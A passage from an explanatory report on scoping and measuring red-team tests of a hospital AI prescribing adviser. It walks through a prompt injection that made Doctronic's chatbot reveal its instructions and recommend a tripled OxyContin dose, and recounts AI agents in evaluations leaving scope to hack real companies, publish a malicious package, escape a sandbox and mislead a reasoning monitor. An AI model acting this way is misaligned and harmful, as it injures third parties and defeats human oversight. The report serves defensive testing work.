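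To protect people when something goes wrong, the agreement might require testers to stop if they see a real patient's record, discover a genuine intruder or slow down the computers on a ward. It also needs a phone number that someone will answer and instructions for undoing changes. If a test planned for 15 days stops on the third because the server crashed, the report should call it unfinished. Otherwise, readers could mistake a lack of successful attacks for a clean result.

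### A scope for the prescribing adviser

A one-page scope for the hospital group might contain the following terms, in which all the details are invented.

| Decision | Agreed terms |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Can an attacker change the drug or dose that a clinician prescribes? |
| Attackers | A vitamin seller who can get letters into records but has no account; a thief who has one nurse's password |
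| Success | The adviser recommends a different drug or dose from the one it recommends for the same patient without the attack. Testers record separately whether a clinician accepts it. |
| Included | Letters, guideline library, approved drug list, model, application, logins, servers, and the clinicians who read the advice |
| Left out | The model's original training; suppliers' own offices and networks |
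| Access | Days 1 to 5: only what the attacker would have. Days 6 to 15: full access, including code, system prompt and logs |
| System | A copy with 500 made-up patients and the software versions planned for release, with no connection to live records |
| Effort | Three testers, 15 working days, $3,000 of AI usage, and 50 repeats of each promising attack |
| Forbidden | Phoning the helpdesk, entering buildings, overloading servers, contacting patients |
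| Consent | Written permission from the hospital group, server company, model supplier and drug-database company; signed agreement from 20 volunteer clinicians |
| Stop if | Real patient data appears, traffic leaves the copy, testers find a genuine intruder, or either side's named contact asks |
| Reporting | Dangerous flaws the same day, everything else within two weeks, and a retest after repairs |

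The clinician is part of the target because the attack works by getting a clinician to prescribe something. A test without clinicians would be cheaper, but it would show only whether the advice changed. The hospital might then assume, without having tested it, that any doctor would notice the change.

The testers can't slip false advice to doctors who are treating patients, so the 20 volunteers work through made-up cases at their normal speed. They know that some cases may contain attacks, but not which ones. This warning probably makes them more suspicious than usual, as a similar one did for the radiologists who learned that some X-rays were fake. The hospital has a serious problem if the volunteers accept the vitamin C anyway, but even if they all reject it, busy colleagues who have had no warning may still accept it.

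The report should also keep the two results separate. An attack that changes the advice has exposed a flaw even if all 20 clinicians catch it, because the group plans to give the adviser to 50,000, some of whom may miss it.

### Mindgard's test of Doctronic

A public dispute in early 2026 was mainly about which system the testers had attacked. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a medical chatbot and an online clinic. In a separate pilot in Utah, its AI can renew some existing prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. Mindgard, a London security company, attacked the public chatbot and published the results in March. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* notes that Mindgard sells tools for finding AI vulnerabilities, so the company benefits when people worry about such vulnerabilities.

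Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* gives the fullest account. The testers began on 9 January and found the vulnerabilities the same day. They worked through the ordinary chat window, so this was a black-box test by direct prompt injection. They got the chatbot to reveal about sixty pages of its hidden instructions, then gave it a fake notice from an imaginary regulator. The notice raised the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin to 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual amount. The chatbot treated the notice as news from after its training data ended.

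One tester then posed as Mason, a patient with chronic back pain who asked only for the standard dose. Doctronic's software writes a summary for the doctor before an online appointment, and Mason's summary recommended the tripled dose. The doctor would have seen a recommendation in the usual format from the clinic's own software, rather than a patient demanding a large amount of an addictive drug. Mindgard adds that doctors are available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to check.

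The software also stored the summary and added it to the chatbot's instructions in the same user's later conversations. If the user deleted the original chat and started another, the false dose would therefore still be in the instructions.

Mindgard limited its test to accounts created for the research and did not try to obtain drugs, read patients' records or affect a real consultation. The test therefore didn't show whether a doctor would have believed the summary. Mindgard published examples rather than a success rate, and it acknowledges that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person.

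Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that nationwide, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it, and that all the company's programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. He told MedCity News that the Utah system is "structurally different". He said it takes medicines from the patient's records, can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and works from a list of 190 drugs, while other software checks doses against outside databases and passes unusual cases to a physician. In Pavelle's view, Mindgard had made a chatbot produce unsafe text, which doesn't authorise a prescription.

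The safeguards Pavelle described are a good answer to the claim that someone could use Mindgard's attack to get OxyContin in Utah. If they work as described, the chatbot could recommend any amount of OxyContin and the renewal software would still block it. Mindgard never attacked that software. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company couldn't prove or disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

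The answer is less convincing for the public service, where a false summary is a problem even if no prescription follows. A doctor might avoid OxyContin and still be misled about another drug, since Mindgard says the method works with any medicine. Pavelle also stressed that the attack took place in a single session and changed nothing for other users. Mindgard's account is consistent with other users being unaffected, but the stored summary carried the false dose into the same user's later sessions.

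Pavelle also questioned the motive for an attack. He doubted there was much of a black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs typical of what the Utah system renews. This is reasonable if the attacker is a patient who wants drugs to sell, but it doesn't cover someone who wants to harm a patient or promote a product. Mindgard suggests that one member of a household could also prepare a misleading conversation for another to use.

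News reports did not always distinguish clearly between the two systems. Axios opened its article by saying researchers had tricked the AI behind Utah's refill bot, and explained further down that they had tested the public chatbot. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, described the difference between the systems as reassuring but not conclusive, which is about right. The test is evidence of a flaw in the public chatbot and a reason to examine anything the Utah system shares with it, but it is not direct evidence about the safeguards in Utah.

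| Question | What Mindgard's test showed | What a scope covering both systems would have added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a user make the public chatbot write a false summary? | Yes | Repeated attempts with several drugs, to measure how often it works |
| Would a doctor accept the summary? | Not tested | Volunteer doctors reading true and false summaries, with 10 minutes for each |
| Does the Utah system share the flaw? | Not tested | A list of shared models, instructions and stored notes, and the same attacks on a copy |
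| Can an attacker get past the renewal checks? | Not tested | Attempts to change the dose, renew a drug off the list, or stop a case from reaching a physician |
| Can someone change the records behind a renewal? | Not tested | A copy of the record and prescription databases, with permission from the organisations that run the originals |

A test like this would have required Doctronic's cooperation and probably the state's, and Mindgard had neither. It contacted Doctronic and sent its findings on 23 January, and an employee replied that the company had passed them to an internal team. Two days later Mindgard received an automatic message saying the case was closed. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it intended to publish, and received another automatic closure. Mindgard had to ask a helpdesk how to disclose a security flaw because there were no rules of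 engagement naming someone on each side to handle the report.

### AI agents that left the test

An agreed scope is of little use if the testers can go outside it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests measured how well the models could hack, not how secure a decision-support system was. But hospitals and testing firms may use similar agents to attack their own systems, and those agents could go outside the agreed scope in the same way.

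All four incidents involved a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find secret text. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Neither had checked every route to the internet before the tests began.

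In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it in four runs. It took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched.

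In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach its intended one and broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

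A human tester in any of these exercises might have phoned someone to check the target, but the models kept going, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless, and that their reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated. These are Anthropic's own assessments, and the company has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

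Anthropic's experiments suggest that stating the scope helps but is not always enough. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A hospital that uses agents as testers therefore needs both written limits and a network that enforces them.

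Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, contains the rules that the company now asks outside testers to follow when they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Several of them would suit a test of the prescribing adviser:

- Prompts should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
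- Testers should check the isolation before every test. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- They should confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target may look for another one.
- A monitor that has the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

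A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning can miss an attack. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Test environments can also fail to contain a model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test environment and reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

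Stopping conditions also depend on someone noticing that a test has gone wrong. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began reading the records, and told the affected organisations four days later. The two it had reached by the end of the month hadn't detected the attacks. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. The three incidents in the July report came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so a manager who checked a few dozen records would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

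Suppose an agent is attacking a copy of the adviser at the fictional Riverside Hospital. The copy's server goes down overnight, and the agent looks for another way to complete the task. If the test network allows outside connections and a real Riverside Hospital exists, the agent could break into the real hospital's systems. Blocking outside connections, choosing a name that nobody uses and ending the run when the server fails would each make this less likely.

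### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a claimed hack of Anthropic led to a dispute about permission. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

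*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for vulnerabilities. As with CodeWall's attack on Lilli, the permission came from a standing policy rather than a negotiated scope. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic accused Cathedral of not following all the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data, in line with good research practice.

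Both companies have reasons to present the test favourably. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. They agree that the agents got in, but Anthropic says the agents did not reach source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. Its spokesperson also said that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

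Suppliers make permission harder to settle. Anthropic can let researchers test its own accounts and settings in a sales program, but only the supplier can permit an attack on the supplier's servers. Chowdhary reported that nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders couldn't tell which kind of attack had taken place. Anthropic stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

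Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. That can be true even if Cathedral broke the rules, but permission affects whether researchers face legal trouble and whether the owner can trust their account of what they touched.

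A hospital group with a standing invitation to researchers could avoid part of this dispute by listing which suppliers' products researchers may test and which kinds of attack each supplier has approved. It could also require them to stop as soon as they reach a real record and to hand over a complete log of what their agents did.

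## What a test result shows about resilience

If the testers use all 15 days and no attack changes the drug or dose that the prescribing adviser recommends, the hospital group has learned something about how well the adviser resists attack. It still doesn't know whether staff would notice an attack that succeeded, whether patients would be safe in the meantime, how quickly engineers could undo the damage, or whether the hospital would learn enough to stop the next attack.

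Penetration tests mostly measure resistance to attack. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) reviewed several ways of assessing resilience in *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* and found that penetration testing and red-teaming focus on intrusion and detection and leave out recovery and adaptation. These exercises are also expensive, so most owners run them as one-off events, and the results depend heavily on the team's skill. Testers who find a way to corrupt the guideline library usually record it and move on, so the test doesn't show whether staff could restore the library while clinicians waited for it.

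Some tests don't measure detection. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results can't show whether the university would have caught any of the testers.

The hospital could give each ability its own measure:

| Ability | Measure for the adviser | How to get it |
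| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting | Share of malicious letters that change the recommended drug or dose | Penetration test |
| Noticing | Hours from a successful attack to the first alarm | Red-team exercise without warning the security staff |
| Working safely | Share of made-up patients who still get the right drug during an attack | Volunteer clinicians work through cases while testers attack |
| Recovering | Hours from the alarm until the adviser gives the same advice as before the attack | Engineers restore a copy that testers have corrupted |
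| Adapting | Success rate of the same attack, and of new variants, after the repair | Retest some weeks later |

Staff may never notice some attacks. The hospital should count those as lasting until the end of the exercise, because leaving them out would make the average time to an alarm look shorter than it was.

### Measuring damage and recovery

Testers can combine several of these abilities in one measure by plotting how well a system does its job over time and taking the area under the curve. Suppose an attack halves the share of patients for whom the adviser gives suitable advice. Engineers fix the problem after two days, and the adviser works normally for the next eight. Over the ten days, it has done 90% of its usual work. If a subtler attack spoils the advice for one patient in ten and nobody notices for ten days, the figure is also 90%. The hospital needs faster repairs in the first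 case and better alarms in the second, so it should look at the curve as well as the area.

The area also depends on how hard someone attacked. A hospital attacked clumsily will seem more resilient than one attacked skilfully, even if their defences are identical. Ligo and colleagues suggest plotting performance against the attacker's total effort instead of time. They would treat resilience as undefined when there has been no attack, so a year without attacks is not evidence that the adviser is resilient.

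They also prefer to measure an attack's effect on the mission, as the Defense Department's guidebook suggests doing when setting a test's scope. In one military simulation they describe, an attack halved the systems' performance but had little effect on the mission.

Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, offer a formula that takes the owner's priorities into account. The loss of resilience over a period is

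ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight the owner gives to goal i, and the weights add up to 1. The term nⱼ is the number of time steps in which the attacker disrupted service j, and cᵢⱼ is how much one such disruption harms goal i.

Suppose the hospital gives correct advice a weight of 0.8 and availability a weight of 0.2. If an attacker corrupts the guideline library for 3 hours out of 10, and each of those hours loses 10 points for correct advice, the weighted loss is 0.8 × 3 × 10 = 24. If the attacker instead takes the login server offline for 3 hours, and each of those hours loses 10 points for availability, the weighted loss is 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6. The worst possible loss in 10 hours is 100, so the hospital can report losses of 24% and 6% of the maximum.

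The team tried the formula on a simulated office network with a payroll system. Software defenders that set up decoys in advance and quickly restored compromised machines were much more resilient than simpler ones. But a simulator records every successful disruption, whereas a hospital can count only those it discovers, so the fewer its staff noticed, the better its score would look.

The medical-advice trial by Lee and colleagues included a rough measure of recovery within a conversation. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the attacker's recommendation in all 36 of their attacked conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation was still present in 30 conversations with GPT-4o mini, 31 with Gemini and 14 with Haiku. Haiku resisted the attack only slightly better than the other two models but recovered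 from it much more often.

### Three meanings of attack success rate

Most test reports express resistance as an attack success rate. A rate of 5% can mean any of the following:

- **Per attempt:** 5% of all attempts succeeded.
- **At least once in k attempts:** testers had k attempts at each goal, and reached 5% of the goals at least once.
- **Every time in k attempts:** testers repeated each attack k times, and 5% of the attacks worked every time.

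Suppose that a hidden instruction has a 5% chance of changing the recommendation each time the adviser reads it, and that these attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − 0.95ᵏ, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is 0.05ᵏ.

| Attempts (k) | Per attempt | At least once | Every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
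| 100 | 5% | 99.4% | Practically zero |

One report could therefore give this flaw a rate of 5% and another could give it 99.4%, and both would be right.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If five of 100 different letters always work and the other 95 never do, the rate per attempt is still 5%, but sending each letter 100 times doesn't help the attacker, and all three measures stay at 5%. Real systems tend to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. The formula's estimate was close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, so it is a poor basis for predicting the results of thousands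 of attempts.

The three measures can also be close together when an attack is strong. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, the injection worked in 94% of runs. Across the 36 combinations of scenario and model, with three runs each, it worked at least once in 35 (97%) and all three times in 33 (92%).

The right measure depends on the harm. If one overdose would be a disaster, the hospital should measure how often an attacker succeeds at least once. The success rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how many prescriptions the vitamin seller could influence. The rate of success on every attempt identifies attacks that someone could rely on, such as an instruction that must work on the one day a particular patient is in hospital.

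Researchers have confused these measures in published comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of two ways to make a model answer harmful requests. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but it gave its own method 392 attempts at each request and the older method only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

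Chouldechova and colleagues then sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in another study. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that made the model's answers more random, and it complied with 83% of the requests at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in the other study scored 88%, although that study used a different judge.

### Who decides that an attack worked

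The automated judge in a large test makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose malicious letters change the adviser's recommendation 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but flags 5% of harmless answers. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and most reported successes will be false. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a judge can be 80% accurate on each of two equally vulnerable systems and still give them rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

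Some judges even give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful in all k verdicts. Going from one verdict to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. One method's rate fell from 96% to 80%. When the team removed the randomness from the judge, the rates didn't fall, so the whole drop came from that randomness. Repeating the verdict tests only the judge's consistency, so to find out whether an attack is reliable, the hospital's testers would have to send the letter itself ten times.

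*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models rechecked every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. This removes many false alarms, but rechecking only the apparent successes can't recover real ones that the first judge missed.

Developers also report their results in different forms. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave injection success rates for four settings and several attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google published no injection test. A hospital could not have ranked the companies' models from these figures.

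### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models and worked in 44 simulated jobs with made-up tools and data. In one example, a user persuaded a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Software judged the attempts first, and experts from a government AI institute could hear appeals.

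More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The organisers' main measure was the success rate per session, which averaged 12.7%. Participants got every model to break the rules in every way they targeted, so the success rate by type of violation was 100%. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. This is a reason to spend more of the prescribing adviser's test on referral letters than on typed requests.

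The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they produced nearly all of the behaviours on most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates apply to an attacker who has a good collection of working attacks, not to someone starting from nothing.

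A later contest dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a malicious email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

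The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, so even a 0.5% rate meant roughly 60 successes, which covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes against all the models rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also transferred best to the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5, so a supplier that had tested Opus 4.5 only with those attacks would have reported a perfect score.

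Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote an attack, and they knew which action the model had to take. A vitamin seller wouldn't know what the clinician had asked. But the contest allowed only one turn, so participants couldn't adjust an attack in response to the model's answer.

### Attackers who study the defence

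Most developers of prompt injection defences test them against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

In one of the team's methods, a language model repeatedly rewrote an attack and kept the versions that came closest to working. In another, a model learned from rewards which attacks succeeded. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 people, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had worked and not just exploited the scoring.

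A defence called Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. For the adviser, this would mean repeating the clinician's question after the referral letter. Old attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but the rewriting method succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before answering the request, rather than trying to distract the model from the request.

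Filters did little better. The team got past three of the four it tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

On a selection of scenarios, the human participants collectively beat every defence, while the automated rewriting succeeded 69% of the time and the fixed list of attacks never succeeded.

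These are not estimates of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. The researchers had plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to beat. When they attacked filters, they could also see the filter's score for how suspicious each attempt looked, which an outsider usually can't. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of resilience, and a hospital should ask a supplier whether anyone who understood the defence has tried to beat it.

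### Counting findings

Some exercises produce a list of problems but no failure rate. In autumn 2024, the US Defense Department asked more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, to test three popular language models for two uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. According to the Defense Health Agency, the testers produced more than 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities.

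The official accounts don't include the number of attempts, so nobody can turn 800 findings into a success rate. Getting 800 findings from 1,000 attempts would suggest much weaker resilience than getting them from 100,000. The accounts also don't break the findings down by model or severity, or include how many people reported the same problem. Some findings were biases, which can harm patients without any attacker.

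The list can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming is meant to find examples of bad behaviour, and one good example is enough to show that a problem exists. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* reports that the department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers. Such a benchmark would be good for checking that old problems haven't returned, but it would become a weaker test of security as suppliers learned to pass it.

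The number of findings also depends on who is looking. In the university comparison, ten professionals each spent up to ten hours on the same network. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13, and one found only three. Most of them found the same two flaws, while most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

A university that had hired only one of the ten testers would have learned of at most 27% of the known flaws, even if that tester had written a competent report. An eleventh tester would probably have found flaws that the first ten missed. Findings might overlap more on a smaller target, and the scoring in this test rewarded difficult finds over obvious ones.

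Some of the differences came from the testers' tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through its web interface, which the agent system ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble with graphical screens. None of the professionals broke into an old server, because their browsers rejected its outdated encryption. ARTEMIS worked from a command line, so it could set its software to ignore the outdated encryption and get in. A hospital with money for two tests would therefore do better to hire a different kind of tester for the second than to repeat the first.

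### "It passed, so it is secure"

A supplier might tell the hospital that testers attacked the adviser and failed, so criminals will fail too. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The testers attacked in the ways that real attackers will.
2. They tried about as hard as real attackers will.
3. The adviser will not change after the test.
4. The testers would have noticed a success.

Representative attackers are hard to hire, even with a well-chosen threat model, because a few unusual people can greatly affect the result. In the most versatile attack in the indirect injection contest, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, this attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 successful versions came from one participant. Without that person, the models would have looked safer. Willison (2026), a software developer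 who writes about language models, similarly thought that an AI assistant's success in withstanding 6,000 attacks did not guarantee that it would withstand a more sophisticated one.

The assumption that testers try harder than attackers is more reasonable when the attacker is weak. Three testers working for 15 days may well try harder than a vitamin seller with $5,000, but they are unlikely to match a criminal group that can practise on its own copy of the model for months. The university's testers had ten hours each, and most commercial penetration tests last one or two weeks. A tester who made only one attempt per goal against Opus 4.5 would have failed more than 95% of the time, although 100 attempts were usually enough to succeed.

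The hospital will certainly change the adviser by adding guidelines, connecting new software and replacing the model, and any of these changes can invalidate the test result. Even the same model can behave very differently in another setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 out of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

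Changes can also make a system safer. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An old test result can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and the hospital needs a new test either way.

Whether testers notice a successful attack depends on what they look for. The test scope for the prescribing adviser counts only a changed drug or dose as a success. If a hidden instruction removed the sentence "check kidney function first" but did not change the prescription, the testers would record a failed attack. Successes are also harder to notice when the model's answer hides them. In about 53% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action in the contest, its final answer also met the organisers' criteria, which included hiding the attack. For Opus 4.5, the figure was about 24%. Someone who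 read only the answers would have missed many of the successes, so testers should also check the logs for what the software did.

The hospital cannot safely assume any of the four premises, but it can make each more plausible. It can hire varied testers and tell them how the defences work, pay for many attempts, retest after every important change, and have people check a sample of the apparent failures.

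### What a passed test does establish

A passed test establishes that particular people, with particular access and a known number of attempts, didn't achieve a defined kind of success against one version of a system. For the adviser, an honest summary might read as follows, with invented details:

"Three testers sent version 2.1 of the adviser 4,000 malicious letters of 80 kinds, first as outsiders and then with access to the code and logs. No letter changed the recommended drug or dose. We did not test calls to the helpdesk, recovery from backups or the alarms on the live system."

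This result makes it less likely that the adviser has a flaw that is easy to find, and it means that an attacker who copies any of the 80 kinds of letter will probably fail. Testers can also learn whether a repair worked by sending the same letters before and after it. If a letter succeeds in 14 of 50 attempts before the repair and one of 50 after it, that is strong evidence of an improvement against that letter, but it isn't evidence about a letter written to defeat the repair.

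The number of attempts limits what a clean result can show. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in a test the company published in July 2026. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, zero successes would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They weren't, because nobody can sample attacks that people haven't invented yet. In a separate test by Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

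Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence secure, because a clean result means only that the test did not show it to be broken. This is true of any trial-and-error test, but a serious attempt that fails is still stronger evidence than a casual one. Willison accepts that developers have made injection much harder by training their models, but he still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. After a clean test, the hospital could reasonably let the adviser suggest antibiotics to clinicians, who can reject them. It would need much better evidence before letting the adviser change the dose on an infusion pump on its own.

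## Exposure and how it grows with the number of users

Testers can measure how often a malicious letter changes the prescribing adviser's recommendation, but they can't tell from a test how many such letters will arrive after release. That number depends partly on how many clinicians use the adviser.

### What exposure measures

To measure exposure, the hospital group has to count the opportunities for attack over a stated period, whether or not anyone attempts an attack. For hidden instructions, it counts the outside letters that the adviser reads, and for stolen passwords, the accounts that a thief could use.

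*Exposure*, a glossary entry from the standards agency NIST, gives two definitions: the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk, and the combination of a risk's likelihood and impact. Under the second, the hospital group could reduce its exposure by making each successful attack less harmful, even if the adviser read just as many letters. It is clearer to say that the exposure stays the same and the loss is smaller.

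Suppose the adviser reads one outside letter for every two user-days. The change from pilot to general release then looks like this:

| Quantity | Example | Pilot | General release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack surface | Ways for outside text to reach the adviser | 1 | 1 |
| Number of flaws | The adviser follows hidden instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure | Outside letters read in 90 days | 9,000 | 2,250,000 |
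| Size of loss | Patients affected by one malicious letter | 1 | 1 |

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy* (2009), a standard from an industry consortium, draws similar distinctions. It divides the frequency of losses into contact (how often an attacker comes across the target), action (how likely the attacker is to then attack it) and vulnerability (how likely the attack is to succeed), and treats the size of the loss separately. Contact is close to exposure as defined here, but the standard uses "vulnerability" to mean a probability rather than a flaw.

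The standard compares contact to collisions between two kinds of particle suspended in a fluid, which happen more often when there are more particles. It also distinguishes random contact from intentional contact, in which the attacker seeks out a particular target. The particle comparison works for a criminal who emails every address he can find, but not for a spy who wants one general's password and doesn't care how many other people have accounts.

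### A simple model

The number of successful attacks to expect over a period is

expected successful attacks = users × attempts per user × chance of success per attempt

All the rates for the adviser in this section are illustrative. Suppose one outside letter in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and each instruction has a 2% chance of changing the recommended drug. In 90 days, the pilot would receive 0.9 malicious letters, or 0.0045 per user, and general release would receive 225. The model gives

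- pilot: 200 × 0.0045 × 0.02 = 0.018 successful attacks
- general release: 50,000 × 0.0045 × 0.02 = 4.5 successful attacks.

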